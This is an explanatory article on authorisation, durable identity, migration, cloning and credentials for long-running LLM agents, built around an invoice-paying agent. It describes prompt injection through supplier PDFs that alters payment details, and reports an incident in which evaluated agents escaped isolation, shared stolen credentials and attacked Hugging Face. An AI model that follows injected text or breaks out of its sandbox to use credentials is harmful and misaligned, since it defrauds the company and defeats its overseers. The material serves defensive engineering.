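# Capability-based authorisation and persistent identity for autonomous software agents

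## How an agent acts, and how computers decide who may do what

Capability-based authorisation controls what a program may do by giving it specific, unforgeable permissions, each for a named resource, instead of a general right to act. Persistent identity lets other systems recognise a program as the same one after it has restarted, moved to another machine or changed its keys. Both ideas are older than current AI, but engineers now apply them to software agents, which are programs in which a language model (an AI system that reads and writes text) chooses actions that other software carries out. Such an agent can run for months, read documents from strangers and spend money, and it may act differently when given the same instructions again.

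### The agent loop

An agent might pay a company's invoices, for example. Suppliers email their bills as PDF files, and the agent checks each bill against the company's purchase orders and instructs the bank to pay. The large language model (LLM) chooses what to do, and the harness does everything else. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), a study of agents that write software, defines the harness as the "non-learned code around the LLM".

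The harness starts a history with the task and sends it to the model, along with a list of available tools. The model returns text. If the text contains no request to use a tool, the harness treats it as the final answer and stops. Otherwise the harness runs the tool, adds the output to the history and sends the longer history back to the model. For the invoice agent, the model might return a request to open a certain PDF on one pass and a request to pay 4,200 euros to a certain account on a later pass.

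A model does not act directly on outside systems such as a bank. *SkVM* (2026) describes a harness that sits between the model and its surroundings. The harness registers the tools, dispatches the calls and controls how much of the history fits into the model's limited context window. A tool call is therefore only a request. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) calls it a tool proposal, meaning a tool's name with concrete arguments. *Agentao* (2026), a harness design, attaches a stable identifier to each proposal so that an auditor can later match the decision to allow it with what the tool then did. Choosing a tool and running it are separate steps, so a proposal can be checked before the tool runs.

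That room matters because nobody knows in advance what the agent will propose. In a conventional payment program, the programmer writes out the order of the steps, and an auditor can read them. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) points out that an agent's sequence of calls emerges while the program runs, from a history that includes material nobody at the company wrote.

### Identification, authentication and authorisation

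When a guest arrives at a hotel and gives a name, that is identification, a claim about who someone is. The clerk checks the claim by comparing the guest's face with a passport, which is authentication. The clerk then finds that the guest's booking covers room 412 until Friday and issues a key card. That is authorisation, the decision about what this person may do. Each step can go wrong without the others. A guest with a valid passport still can't get into room 413, and a thief who picks up the card for 412 can open the door without giving a name.

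Computer security has used the same distinctions for half a century. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines authenticating as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, and authorising as granting a principal access to certain information. A principal, which need not be a person, is the entity to which a system grants permissions, and thus what the paper calls "the unit of accountability in a computer system".

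In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the Australian Cyber Security Centre and agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom tell developers to build each agent as a distinct principal with its own keys or certificates. In practice, people commonly give their personal or work logins to agents, according to *Back to the Future* (2026), a post from NIST, the US standards institute. If a finance director does this, the bank's records will show the director paying every invoice, and nobody can later tell which payments the director actually made.

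Standards for agent identity and authorisation are unsettled. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public whether an agent's identifying data should stay fixed or last only for one task, and how an agent might prove its authority to perform a specific action. The paper received over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026).

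### Keys, signatures and hashes

Using a password means sending it, and anyone who intercepts it can use it too. Public-key cryptography avoids this by giving the holder two linked numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. Software combines the private key with a message to produce a digital signature. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature came from the matching private key and that nobody has altered the message since. With a sound algorithm and a long enough key, nobody can work out the private key from the public key in a practical amount of time.

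Signatures are also used for authentication. A bank's server sends a fresh random number, the program signs it, and the server checks the signature. The private key never leaves its owner, and an eavesdropper gains nothing by replaying the answer, because the next number will be different. But a signature proves only that someone used the private key, so a thief with a copy of the key can produce equally valid signatures.

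A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, the hash. The same data always gives the same hash, and nobody can practically find other data with the same hash. So a person can publish the hash of an unguessable value today and reveal the value next year, and anyone can check that the value has not changed.

A credential is data that proves an identity or a permission. One example is a certificate, in which an issuer signs a statement that a certain public key belongs to a certain name. Decentralised identifiers, which the Australian guidance lists among the options for agents, let a holder use keys to prove control of an identifier without a central registry. Many agents today rely on something cruder, an API key, which is a secret string that an online service accepts from anyone who sends it. NIST notes that API keys do not prove identity and that people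 often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs.

### Lists, monitors and ambient authority

Once the bank's server knows which principal is asking, it needs a rule about what that principal may do. This is often an access-control list, which is kept with the resource and names the principals who may use it. The list for the company's payment account might let the auditor read the balance, the finance director read it and make payments, and the invoice agent make payments. The requester supplies only proof of identity. A capability instead works like the hotel's key card. The requester presents an unforgeable token that specifies the resource and the permitted operations.

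A reference monitor applies the rule by checking every action and allowing or denying it. Computer scientists usually trace the idea to Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), a report for the US Air Force. A reference monitor works only if no action can bypass it, nobody can tamper with it, and it is small enough to test and analyse thoroughly. A language model meets none of these conditions. Muruaga concludes that an instruction in the model's prompt, such as "always ask before deleting", is not equivalent to a gate outside the model, because the model can ignore the instruction.

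The system also has to make this check each time. Saltzer and Schroeder were already wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. The Australian guidance describes how an attacker could take over one component of a customer support agent, then use old authorisation decisions that the agent still relies on to reach customers' accounts.

The standard principle for how much the rule should allow is least privilege, which means that every program should run with the fewest permissions its job requires. Because the payment program's steps are fixed, someone can work out that minimum by reading its code. Booth and colleagues ask how to set it for an agent whose necessary actions are not fully predictable at deployment, and nobody has a general answer.

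In practice, the easy option is to let the agent run with all the permissions of the person who started it. This is called ambient authority, and it means the program only has to name a resource to act on it, because it already has permission. An invoice agent that runs under the finance director's login can pay any account and open any file that the director can, whether or not the invoice requires it. Because the model chooses which resources to name and the harness acts on them with the director's permissions, the agent could become a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its own permissions for someone who lacks them.

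The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe a similar hypothetical case. An organisation uses an agent for procurement and, to reduce friction, gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, reviewing those permissions only once, at the start. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses. The attacker can now alter contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action. The same guidance tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Paying invoices is risky and sensitive, so a company that uses an agent for it anyway has more reason to keep the agent's permissions narrow.

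### Why a tool call is an untrusted request

The company wrote the invoice agent's task and a supplier wrote the PDF, but the model receives both as text in one history. Prompt injection exploits this by using text that arrives as data to steer the model towards actions its user did not ask for. *ToolFence* (2026) adds that an injection may change only a call's arguments, so a call to pay an invoice could have the right supplier and amount but the wrong account number. Developers can train a model to favour genuine instructions or mark for it which text is data, but *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, objects that these methods try to add a distinction that the technology does not inherently make. Bouras and colleagues treat every tool call as an untrusted request, even when a trusted user set the task, because the model has read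 trusted and untrusted text together. Their harness looks up permissions stored outside the conversation instead of inferring them from the call. The focus is then on what the agent could do if an injection succeeded, rather than on whether one will. Muruaga's example is that an agent can leak documents if it has a tool for sending messages outside the company, but cannot without one, whatever text it reads.

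How often injection succeeds depends heavily on the model and the test. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models. About 3% succeeded, with rates for individual models ranging from 0.5% to 8.5%. The attackers could see the whole conversation, which someone emailing a false invoice normally could not. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) reports that none of 140 multi-step attacks worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. The two results may be consistent, since zero successes in 140 tries is compatible with a true rate of about 2%. Newer models may well do better, but an attacker can try again. At a 0.5% success rate, someone who sends 200 hostile invoices can expect roughly one success, if the attempts are independent.

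Limiting permissions does not stop every such loss. An agent that pays invoices needs permission to pay them, so an attacker can use a forged invoice to exploit that permission. Bouras and colleagues accept that an injection can misuse authority that the agent holds for good reason. Many harnesses ask the user to approve any action outside a default range, though NIST warns that people who see too many requests learn to click "allow" without reading. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, the NCSC advises reducing both the likelihood and the impact of injection, and reconsidering whether to use a language model at all where the remaining risk is intolerable.

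### A year of paying invoices

Suppose the company accepts that risk and runs its invoice agent for a year. The process restarts every night, so about 365 running copies, or execution instances, follow one another, and each has to read stored records to find out what the last one was doing. During the year, the company replaces the language model, and the agent keeps its name but makes decisions differently. A thief also copies the agent's private key and can sign payment orders that pass every mathematical check. Throughout the year, the agent hands PDFs to a sub-agent, a second agent that it starts only to read them. The sub-agent reads the text most likely to contain an injection, but it doesn't need to pay anyone.

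The bank receives only a signed payment order. Before any money moves, the bank and the company's own software must determine who is acting and what this instance may do.

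## What stays the same when an agent is restarted, moved or copied

The company treats all execution instances of its invoice agent as one agent, although each instance lasts only as long as its process. A durable identity is whatever lets other systems treat many instances as the same agent. To build such an identity, a designer has to decide which parts of the agent must carry over between instances and which the company can replace.

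### The persistent part of an agent

One proposal comes from Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*. They write the persistent part of an agent as P = (I, M, B):

- I, the identity, is a stored record of such things as the agent's name, relationships and values.
- M, the memory, is the private information that the agent keeps between runs, including its unfinished work. For the invoice agent, this would include which invoices it has paid and which are waiting.
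- B, the body, is the versioned software, including code, prompts, tools, policies and tests.

The company can replace everything except the persistent part, P. The execution substrate, E = (R, H, D), consists of the model (R, for "reasoner"), the harness (H) and the host machine (D). The interaction surfaces, S, are the email accounts, chat sessions and programming interfaces through which the agent exchanges messages. An execution instance, A = P ▷ (E, S), is the persistent part running on a particular substrate with particular surfaces attached. When the invoice agent restarts at night, one instance ends and another begins, while P stays on the disk.

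People often describe an agent as a model plus a harness. Zhao and Zhao accept that this explains what the agent does at a given moment, but it does not explain why the program running in June is the same agent as the one running in January, since the company running it may have replaced both the model and the harness in between.

P changes as well, because memory grows with every invoice and programmers fix bugs in the body. Continuity therefore has to allow for different versions of P. It also requires a lineage, meaning records that connect each version to the one before it, and someone with the authority to do so must have approved each transition. Two execution instances share a durable identity if an authorised lineage connects the versions of P that they run.

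For a pure migration, which changes only the substrate or the surfaces, the conditions are exact. Let vI, vM and vB stand for the versions of the three parts, and let the move happen between time t and time t+1:

- vI(t+1) = vI(t)
- vM(t) ≤ vM(t+1)
- vB(t+1) = vB(t)

The identity and the body must stay the same. The symbol ≤ means that the later memory continues the earlier one in a way an auditor can trace. The agent may add new invoices or convert its files to a new format, but it may not start again from nothing. If the company wants to install new payment code during the move, it must authorise that separately, so that nobody can hide a software upgrade in a change of server.

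### Moving the agent to another server

Zhao and Zhao list six invariants, which are conditions that every valid migration must satisfy:

- I1, identity and lineage: The move preserves the identity record and its documented descent. Any update to the record follows declared rules.
- I2, memory: Memory and unfinished work continue from their earlier versions, and nothing silently resets them.
- I3, body: The new host runs the same revision of the software, unless someone has separately authorised a new one.
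- I4, authority: At most one cooperating instance may continue the agent and act on the outside world in its name.
- I5, environment: If the new host offers more or less than the old one, the difference is visible and does not pass for a change of identity.
- I6, self-description: The names of the host, the process or the chat account do not overwrite the agent's own name.

I6 matters in practice because agents do confuse these names, as Zhao and Zhao found in *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026). They gave 16 invented identities to each of three models, making 48 agents. When asked for one fact at a time, such as their name, all 48 gave it. When asked to describe themselves in four sentences, only 14 mentioned their own name, while 39 mentioned the label of the software package they were running on. In a follow-up with eight identities, no agent gave all three expected identifiers in an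 open description, but seven did once the prompt listed what to include. Each result rests on a single answer per combination, but asking an agent who it is still seems a poor way to check whether a migration has worked.

Suppose the company moves the invoice agent from an office server to a cloud server while three invoices are waiting. The migration protocol has six steps:

1. Quiesce and fence. The old instance stops taking new work and finishes or cancels what it has started. The software then raises the authority epoch, a number that goes up whenever the right to continue the agent changes hands. Any system that checks the number will now reject requests from the old instance.
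2. Checkpoint. The software records the versions of I, M and B, the three waiting invoices, and how far the agent has read in its mailbox. It can leave out secret keys and record only where to find them.
3. Validate. Before changing anything on the cloud server, the software checks the hashes, file formats and lineage of the checkpoint, and whether the new server provides what the waiting tasks need.
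4. Bind. The cloud server connects the agent to the model, services and credentials that it will use there.
5. Rehydrate. The server installs the memory, loads the identity and the body as separate inputs, and opens new sessions. It accepts no work while the checkpoint is incomplete.
6. Verify and resume. The new instance passes health and continuity checks and acquires a new epoch. It settles what happened to any action with an unclear outcome, then resumes the same three tasks.

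The greatest danger for an agent that pays people is an unclear outcome. The old instance may have sent a payment order and stopped before the bank's reply arrived. Zhao and Zhao therefore require the agent to record each action before taking it, with an idempotency key (a unique label that lets the receiver recognise a repeated request). If the bank can report whether it carried out the order, the new instance checks. If the bank ignores repeated orders with the same key, the new instance can safely send the order again. If the bank does neither, the software must stop and leave the matter unresolved, because sending the order again could pay the supplier twice.

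The protocol also covers a failed move. Until the new instance is active, an operator can cancel the transfer and restart the old instance, but only after confirming that no new instance is running. Once the new instance is active, the old one must stay fenced, even if its server was only disconnected and later reconnects.

### Two other designs

SoulAuth (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), an open-source login system for people and AI agents, has a narrower notion of identity. It gives each actor an ActorIdentity, a permanent record to which all its other records refer. This record is separate from the actor's account, credentials, login session, running process and the client software used for login, so the company can change any of these without creating a new actor. If the bank's log instead identified the invoice agent by its key, the agent's history would split whenever the key changed.

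SoulAuth has ten rules. One forbids reinterpreting past events using current data, and another forbids giving a retired identifier to anyone else. Another separates authentication from authority, so logging in does not give an agent permission to pay. Wang and colleagues also distinguish being the same actor from still being trusted. After the company moves the invoice agent to a new server, the agent is still the same actor, but the bank may want it to log in again.

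They do not think every program needs an ActorIdentity. A process that exists for one request can do without one if another program is responsible for it. The invoice agent needs one because it lasts for months and must account for its own payments, but the sub-agent it starts to read a PDF probably does not.

*Agent Identity URI Scheme* (Rodriguez, 2026) identifies an agent by an agent:// name with three parts: the domain of the organisation that vouches for the agent (the trust root), a path that describes what the agent does, and a unique identifier. An agent that approves invoices for a company called Acme would have Acme's domain, the path workflow/approval/invoice and its own identifier. Rodriguez calls the path a "capability path", but it grants no permission. The trust root vouches for this description with a signed token.

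None of the three parts of the identifier includes the server's address. In Rodriguez's example, Acme moves its invoice agent to another cloud provider and updates a lookup record with the new address. A partner company that saved the agent's identifier can still find it. But if a different organisation starts vouching for the agent, or if its path changes, it becomes a new agent with a new identifier.

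### Four cases

Applied to four common events, the designs give these results:

| Event | Zhao and Zhao | SoulAuth | agent:// |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company replaces the model | Same agent | Same actor, though it may have to log in again | Same name |
| Someone wipes the chat history | Same agent, if its memory survives | Same actor | Same name |
| Someone copies the directory to two servers | Shared history; one copy may continue if the copies cooperate | Both can log in as the same actor, if the directory holds its key | Both have the same name |
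| The agent's function changes | Same agent with a new body | Same actor | New agent |

All three designs treat the agent as the same one after its model changes. One objection is that the new model may judge invoices differently, so the company's past experience with the agent may no longer be a good guide. Zhao and Zhao reply that their account concerns causes and administration. Behaviour can't settle which program is the agent, because an authorised successor may behave differently and an unauthorised copy may answer every question about itself correctly. This is a good reason to keep one name in the payment log, but a weaker reason to let the new model keep the old one's spending power.

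Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, address that problem by dividing an agent's life into generations. They hash a description of the agent that includes its code, tools and choice of model, and any change to these starts a new generation with one recorded parent. The new generation receives its parent's permissions only after someone outside its control approves it. The company could combine this with a durable identity, so that the invoice agent keeps its history when the model changes but needs new approval before it can make payments.

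Wiping the chat history need not be serious if the agent has saved what matters. Zhao and Zhao treat a transcript as raw evidence, from which the agent copies selected facts, commitments and pending work into M. If the invoice agent promised a supplier payment by Friday and never saved the promise, wiping the chat erases it. Deleting M as well breaks I2, so Zhao and Zhao would not count the result as a valid continuation. But the ActorIdentity and the agent:// name would both survive, because neither depends on memory.

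The designs disagree most about a change of function. Suppose a company's agent approves invoices and the company wants it to approve expense claims too. Under agent://, the path workflow/approval/invoice does not cover workflow/approval/expense, so the agent needs a second identity, or a new one under the broader path workflow/approval. Rodriguez accepts that this breaks the audit trail, because an auditor can't tell from the names alone that the old agent became the new one. The benefit is that a partner who trusted an invoice approver can't mistake it for an agent with a different function. Rodriguez suggests that future tokens could include the agent's previous name, and that companies should record the link themselves until then.

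The other two designs keep the agent's history, and the company has to control the change another way. Zhao and Zhao require authorisation for new software and for any extra access on the new host. SoulAuth leaves permissions to the systems that the agent logs in to. A new name is safer if those systems grant access to anyone they recognise, as many do. If they check permissions for every action, it adds little protection and needlessly splits the log.

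### Why a name cannot settle the copying case

If an administrator copies the agent's directory to a second server as a backup and someone later starts both copies, they will have the same name, memories, software and private key. Any test that examines only the copies will give the same result for both. A longer or more random identifier distinguishes the agent from every other agent, but not one copy from the other, because both have it. The agent:// token has the same weakness, because its contents identify the agent and its issuer but not the running copy.

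Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, a survey of standards for agent identity, write that one agent identity can run as hundreds of simultaneous instances that all present the same valid credential. Special hardware does not fully solve this. Some processors can run a program in an enclave, an isolated area that even the operating system can't read, and can prove to outsiders which program is running there. But Intel's version, SGX, has no built-in way to distinguish two copies of the same program on one machine. Briongos, Karame and colleagues (2026), in *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications*, examined 72 applications designed for SGX and found 14 vulnerable to cloning. Their tool, CloneBuster, lets an enclave detect a copy on the same machine from the way the two compete for the processor's cache, but they conclude that a comprehensive remedy needs a trusted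 third party.

Lawyers face the same problem when they ask who is liable. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Salib and Goldstein (2026) ask which of two copies is the original, and point out that people can copy the model's weights alone, the weights with the system prompt, or the whole conversation as well. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) lists the question among the field's open problems. A payment system can avoid the question, because the company only has to decide which copy may act now and record that decision outside both copies.

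Authority epochs provide such a rule. Suppose both copies hold epoch 8, and the company chooses the one on the second server and gives it epoch 9. The software that sends payment orders compares each order's epoch with the current one, so it accepts orders marked 9 and rejects orders marked 8. The old copy can't make payments, even if it is still running and still identifies itself as the invoice agent.

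The rule works only where something checks it. Enoch, the open-source implementation by Zhao and Zhao, stores the epoch in the agent's private files and checks it under a lock, so that the epoch can't change between the check and the action. This stops stale processes within one installation. Two servers don't share a lock, so Enoch's export command marks the old installation as fenced, and the new one starts with a higher epoch. If an administrator copies the directory with an ordinary file command instead, both copies hold the same epoch, each passes its own local check, and each can pay the invoice.

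Zhao and Zhao say their design cannot control a detached or malicious copy that has working credentials. To stop one, the bank would have to check epochs itself, the company would have to revoke the copy's credentials, or both would have to rely on an outside service that decides which copy is current. Short-lived tokens and key changes can limit how long a stray copy remains useful.

*Beyond Memory* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a handoff between copies of an agent in which, for a short time, neither copy has authority. The software first removes the old copy's right to write to the agent's records, then gives that right to the new copy in a separate step. If the system crashes in between, the agent is unavailable, but there are never two active writers. For an agent that pays invoices, a delayed payment is usually less harmful than a duplicate one. He and Yu checked a simplified model of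 the protocol by computer, exploring 2.8 million states up to seven steps deep, and found no violations. The check did not cover crashes in the storage system or longer sequences of steps. The protocol also cannot undo a payment that the bank has already made.

### Deliberate copies and restored backups

Sometimes the company will want two copies of an agent, perhaps to clear a backlog at the end of the month. Zhu and Wang show why it should not simply give each copy the original's permissions. In their example, an agent that may spend at most 100 units produces two successors. If each successor inherits that limit, the pair can spend 200 without either exceeding its own limit.

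Their solution is to divide an agent's authority when it forks. A ledger outside the agents records how much the parent has left, and the children's budgets may not add up to more than that. If the parent has spent 30 of its 100 units, the children might receive 40 and 30. The ledger deactivates the parent and activates both children in a single transaction, so all three can never spend at once. In Zhu and Wang's implementation, two active children also may not hold the same kind of permission. One copy of the invoice agent could make payments while the other read the incoming bills, but they could not both make payments. If the company revokes the permissions that an ancestor passed down, every descendant that depends on them loses them too, including any that was offline at the time.

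Restoring a backup raises a similar problem. If the company restores Tuesday's copy of the agent on Friday, the copy's records will omit Wednesday's payments and show a credential that the company cancelled on Thursday as still valid. The design by He and Yu lets the company recover selected data from the backup but always keeps the current permissions, revocations and epoch. Zhu and Wang treat the restored agent as a new generation, even if its files are identical to the old ones, and do not reset the amount that the agent has already spent.

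These guarantees hold only if every payment passes through the component that keeps the ledger. Zhu and Wang's prototype gave the expected result in all 64 replays of their test decisions (28 allowed, 36 denied). But it does not verify who sent a request, so a real deployment would have to add that check.

### Evidence from Enoch and SoulAuth

Zhao and Zhao tested Enoch in three ways, most realistically on an agent that was already in use and had accumulated memories. They moved it from a laptop to a desktop computer and back, replaced OpenAI's Codex with Anthropic's Claude Code, which changed both the model and the harness, and then moved its chat from Slack to Telegram. Its software revision, the identifiers of 22 past tasks, and the hashes of its identity and memory were the same afterwards. The agent had no unfinished work or pending outside actions during these changes. After the move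 to Telegram, Zhao and Zhao confirmed that a startup message arrived but did not test whether the agent would answer a user.

In another test, an agent began a two-stage calculation on a laptop and finished it on a desktop, using a saved intermediate result. The third test moved small arithmetic tasks from Codex to Muse, an AI system that a human operator connected through a file mailbox, and back again. After one qualification run, all five round trips succeeded at the first attempt, as did five control runs that did the same work without switching systems. In another run, the authors deliberately stopped the Muse worker while it was waiting for a reply. The task resumed from its saved checkpoint and finished only once, and the software rejected a late reply meant for the stopped worker.

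Five successes in five attempts are weak evidence of reliability. Even if the runs were independent, a true failure rate as high as 45% would produce that result about one time in twenty. The runs were not fully independent, because the Muse tasks shared one conversation with the operator. Zhao and Zhao do not estimate a failure rate. They say the results support continuity for the setups and simple tasks they tested, but do not show that an agent behaves the same after a move, that every kind of task can move, or that the system can run unattended.

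The Enoch tests omit two cases that matter especially for the invoice agent. Enoch was never interrupted during an action on an outside system, so the tests do not show whether it would avoid a duplicate payment after a crash. Nor was a detached copy run against the original, which is the case that the epoch cannot handle. Rodriguez has even less evidence for agent://. A name that contains no address will obviously survive a change of address, but the lookup service exists only as a simulation inside a single program.

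Wang and colleagues checked version 0.1.0 of SoulAuth against their own rules. It passed all 61 active conformance checks, 188 unit tests and 355 integration checks. Nine further conformance checks remain unsatisfied, and Wang and colleagues call the result partial conformance. An AI agent can log in without a human account and change its keys without becoming a new actor, but the software does not yet separate credentials from identity as cleanly for human users. More seriously, some past events in the audit log still point to a user ID designed for human accounts instead of the permanent ActorIdentity, so an auditor cannot yet rely on SoulAuth to trace every recorded event to the right actor.

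## Short-lived credentials for a running instance

An authority epoch can settle which copy of the invoice agent may act, but the bank still needs evidence that the process contacting it is an instance of that agent. Engineers can give each instance its own credential, which expires within minutes or hours. A permanent secret in the agent's files, shared by every instance, would be simpler, but anyone who read the files, a backup or a log could use it too. Developers commonly deploy short-lived agents, according to NIST, but not all of them realise that the agents' credentials and permissions should also be short-lived.

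Issuing the first secret is a problem because a new process has nothing it can use to prove that it should receive one.

### How the platform identifies a process

Large companies faced this problem before AI agents existed, because they run thousands of small programs that call one another and restart constantly. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard for identifying such programs, called workloads. A SPIFFE identifier has a trust domain, which is the organisation or system that vouches for the workload, and a path, such as /finance/invoice-agent. The path can stay the same for years, even as individual processes start and stop.

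SPIFFE relies on attestation, in which the platform (the machine and its system software) inspects a process and vouches for what it finds. In SPIRE, an open-source implementation of SPIFFE, attestation works like this:

1. An administrator registers a rule on a central server. The rule might give the path /finance/invoice-agent to any process that runs on a certain machine, under a system account named "invoices", from a program file with a certain hash.
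2. The machine authenticates to the server. A cloud provider can sign a statement about which virtual machine it is, and a physical machine can use a security chip.
3. The new instance contacts a helper program on its own machine and requests an identity. It presents no password or key.
4. The helper learns from the operating system which process is at the other end of the connection, then looks up its account and program file. The process does not supply these facts, so it can't lie about them.
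5. If the facts match the rule, the helper generates a key pair and the server signs a certificate that links the public key to the path. The helper gives the instance the certificate and the private key.
6. The certificate lasts an hour by default. After about half that time the helper replaces it, along with the key pair, provided that the rule is still in force.

The instance can now connect to another program, which checks the server's signature and makes the instance prove that it holds the private key. The link between the instance and the durable identity is therefore only as reliable as the administrator's rule and the platform's inspection, and anyone who can edit the rules can give any program the invoice agent's identity.

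A shorter certificate lifetime gives a thief less time to use a stolen copy, but it also makes running instances more vulnerable to outages of the central server, which they depend on for renewal. If a thief copies a one-hour certificate and its key at a random moment, and the helper replaces certificates after 30 minutes, the stolen copy remains valid for another 45 minutes on average. A stolen permanent API key works until somebody notices. With the same one-hour certificates, instances can survive a 30-minute outage. Five-minute certificates, also replaced halfway through their life, would reduce that to two and a half minutes. A short lifetime helps only against a thief who got in once, because one who stays on the machine can copy each new key as it arrives.

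SPIFFE issues valid certificates for the same path to any two processes that match the rule, which is a bigger weakness for agents than for the programs it was designed for. Two copies of a conventional web service are interchangeable, so sharing a path does no harm. But two instances of an agent may have read different documents, and one may be following instructions from a malicious PDF. Booth and colleagues ask how agent systems differ from microservices, the small cooperating programs for which many companies use workload identity, and this is one difference. Each instance does have its own key, so a bank that logs the certificate as well as the path can tell which one made a payment.

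Attestation also depends on where the agent runs. If the finance director starts it on a laptop under a personal account, the operating system reports the same user for the agent as for the director's other programs. NIST warns that this also makes a central register of agents hard to maintain. Many people expect cloud deployments to do better because they can use security hardware and isolate each program. However, NIST expects local agents to persist and recommends running them in a hardened harness or a sandbox.

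A certificate works well when two programs connect directly, but often a gateway between them ends the encrypted connection, so the program behind it never sees the certificate. The WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, has a design that addresses this. The instance sends a signed identity token containing its public key inside the request itself, along with a proof signed with the matching private key. A gateway can forward both, and the final recipient can check them. NIST describes WIMSE as an emerging standard that builds on SPIFFE and on OAuth 2.0, the most common standard for granting limited access to online services.

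### Tokens that a thief cannot use

Under OAuth, an agent usually obtains an access token from an authorisation server and sends it with each request to a service. Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them. NIST points out that a long-lived bearer token may limit what its holder can do but includes no cryptographic proof that the holder is the right one.

DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), which the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2023, ties the token to a key:

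1. The instance generates a key pair. When it requests a token, it includes a proof, which is a small signed message containing its public key.
2. The authorisation server puts a hash of that public key into the token.
3. For every request to the bank, the instance signs a new proof. This contains the type of request, the address, the time, a unique number and a hash of the token.
4. The bank checks the signature, and checks that the key in the proof matches the hash in the token. It also checks that the proof is recent, that it fits this request and that nobody has used its number before.

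Someone who finds the token in a log can't use it, because they can't complete step 3. Copying an old proof doesn't help either, because each proof works for only one address and soon expires.

Agents can look for and steal credentials themselves. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* describes an incident investigated by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. About 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation during a cybersecurity evaluation set up an unauthorised communication channel, and around 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents found working credentials and shared access information with one another. If those credentials were bearer tokens, DPoP would have made them useless to any agent without the key. It would not have stopped the agents from exploiting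 software vulnerabilities, which they also did.

DPoP leaves two gaps that matter for payments. The proof covers the address and type of a request but not its contents, so a compromised gateway could change the account number in a payment order without invalidating the proof. The company would need to sign the order's contents to prevent that. DPoP also doesn't prevent a prompt injection from steering the agent into paying a criminal, because the agent signs the proof with its own key and every check succeeds.

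### Keeping the key out of the agent's reach

A SPIFFE certificate identifies the workload calling the bank, but not who wrote the software or which organisation operates it. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a proposed set of security protocols for agents that work across organisations, adds an Agent Identity Card. This signed credential covers the agent's developer, code package, operator and deployment context, each with its own signature. If a software firm wrote the invoice agent and the company operates it, an attacker who takes over the company's servers could misuse the company's signature, but could not forge the firm's signature on an altered version of the code.

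Zou and colleagues argue that SPIFFE binds a key only to a workload instance. That is somewhat unfair, because a registration rule can require a particular program hash before the server issues anything. But the bank can't see that rule, whereas it could check the card. The card is limited too, because a signature on a code package shows that the developer approved the package but doesn't by itself show that the running process came from it. Something still has to inspect the process to establish that.

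InterSAGE also requires an agent to sign a record of every action, and links the records by hashes so that nobody can remove one undetected. A trusted kernel, which is privileged software the agent can't alter, protects the private key. The agent submits data to be signed and gets back a signature, but never the key. By default, SPIRE gives the private key to the process. This is riskier for an agent than for a conventional program because a model can copy anything it reads into an email or a log, so the key should never be somewhere the model's tools can read.

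How much protection this gives depends on what holds the key. If ordinary software holds it, an intruder with full control of the machine may be able to read the key from memory. A security chip that signs internally does not release the key, so the intruder can obtain signatures only while they control the machine. In either case, a misled agent can still get a false payment order signed unless the signing software checks what it signs. Zou and colleagues call InterSAGE a positioning paper and leave proofs, performance measurements and deployment experience to later publications, so there is no evidence yet of how well it works.

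### Permissions after a restart, a restore or a fork

A new instance with a new key can still inherit old permissions if its saved state lists what the agent was allowed to do. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026), a runtime for long-lived agents that borrows ideas from operating systems, separates what an agent can request from what it has authority to do. Loading new skills, writing its own tools or restarting from a saved image changes the requests available to the model but adds no authority over existing resources.

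Agent libOS applies this rule when it forks an agent from a checkpoint. Let R be the permissions recorded in the checkpoint, N the permissions that the source process holds now, and T the ceiling that the host has set for the task, if there is one. The new process receives

R ∩ N ∩ T

which means only the permissions found in all three. The result can never include anything outside N, so a fork can't revive a permission that the company has since revoked. The same goes for a one-time approval that the agent has used since the checkpoint. There is a cost, because the rule also drops any permission that the company granted after the checkpoint, since that is missing from R. Someone has to grant it again.

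An ordinary restart is simpler because the same process continues from its stored state and no second one appears. Zhang still requires the runtime to check permissions just before an action, instead of relying on an earlier check. The process must be live and hold a capability for that resource, the action must be within the task's ceiling, and a fixed policy or a person must approve it. There must also be enough budget left, and the action must go through a component that the runtime controls. Each condition is necessary, so a person's approval can't make up for a missing capability. Records of past decisions don't count as permission. If yesterday's log shows that the finance director approved a payment, an auditor can use that record, but the agent can't use it to authorise a payment today.

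The image an agent starts from can list the permissions it needs. Agent libOS treats this list as information for the administrator and grants no permissions based on it. An agent can still gain authority when the host deliberately grants more, when it receives access to something it has just created, or when a trusted setup step gives it a private working folder. If the host sets no explicit ceiling, later grants have no limit, and the protection depends on the administrator's care.

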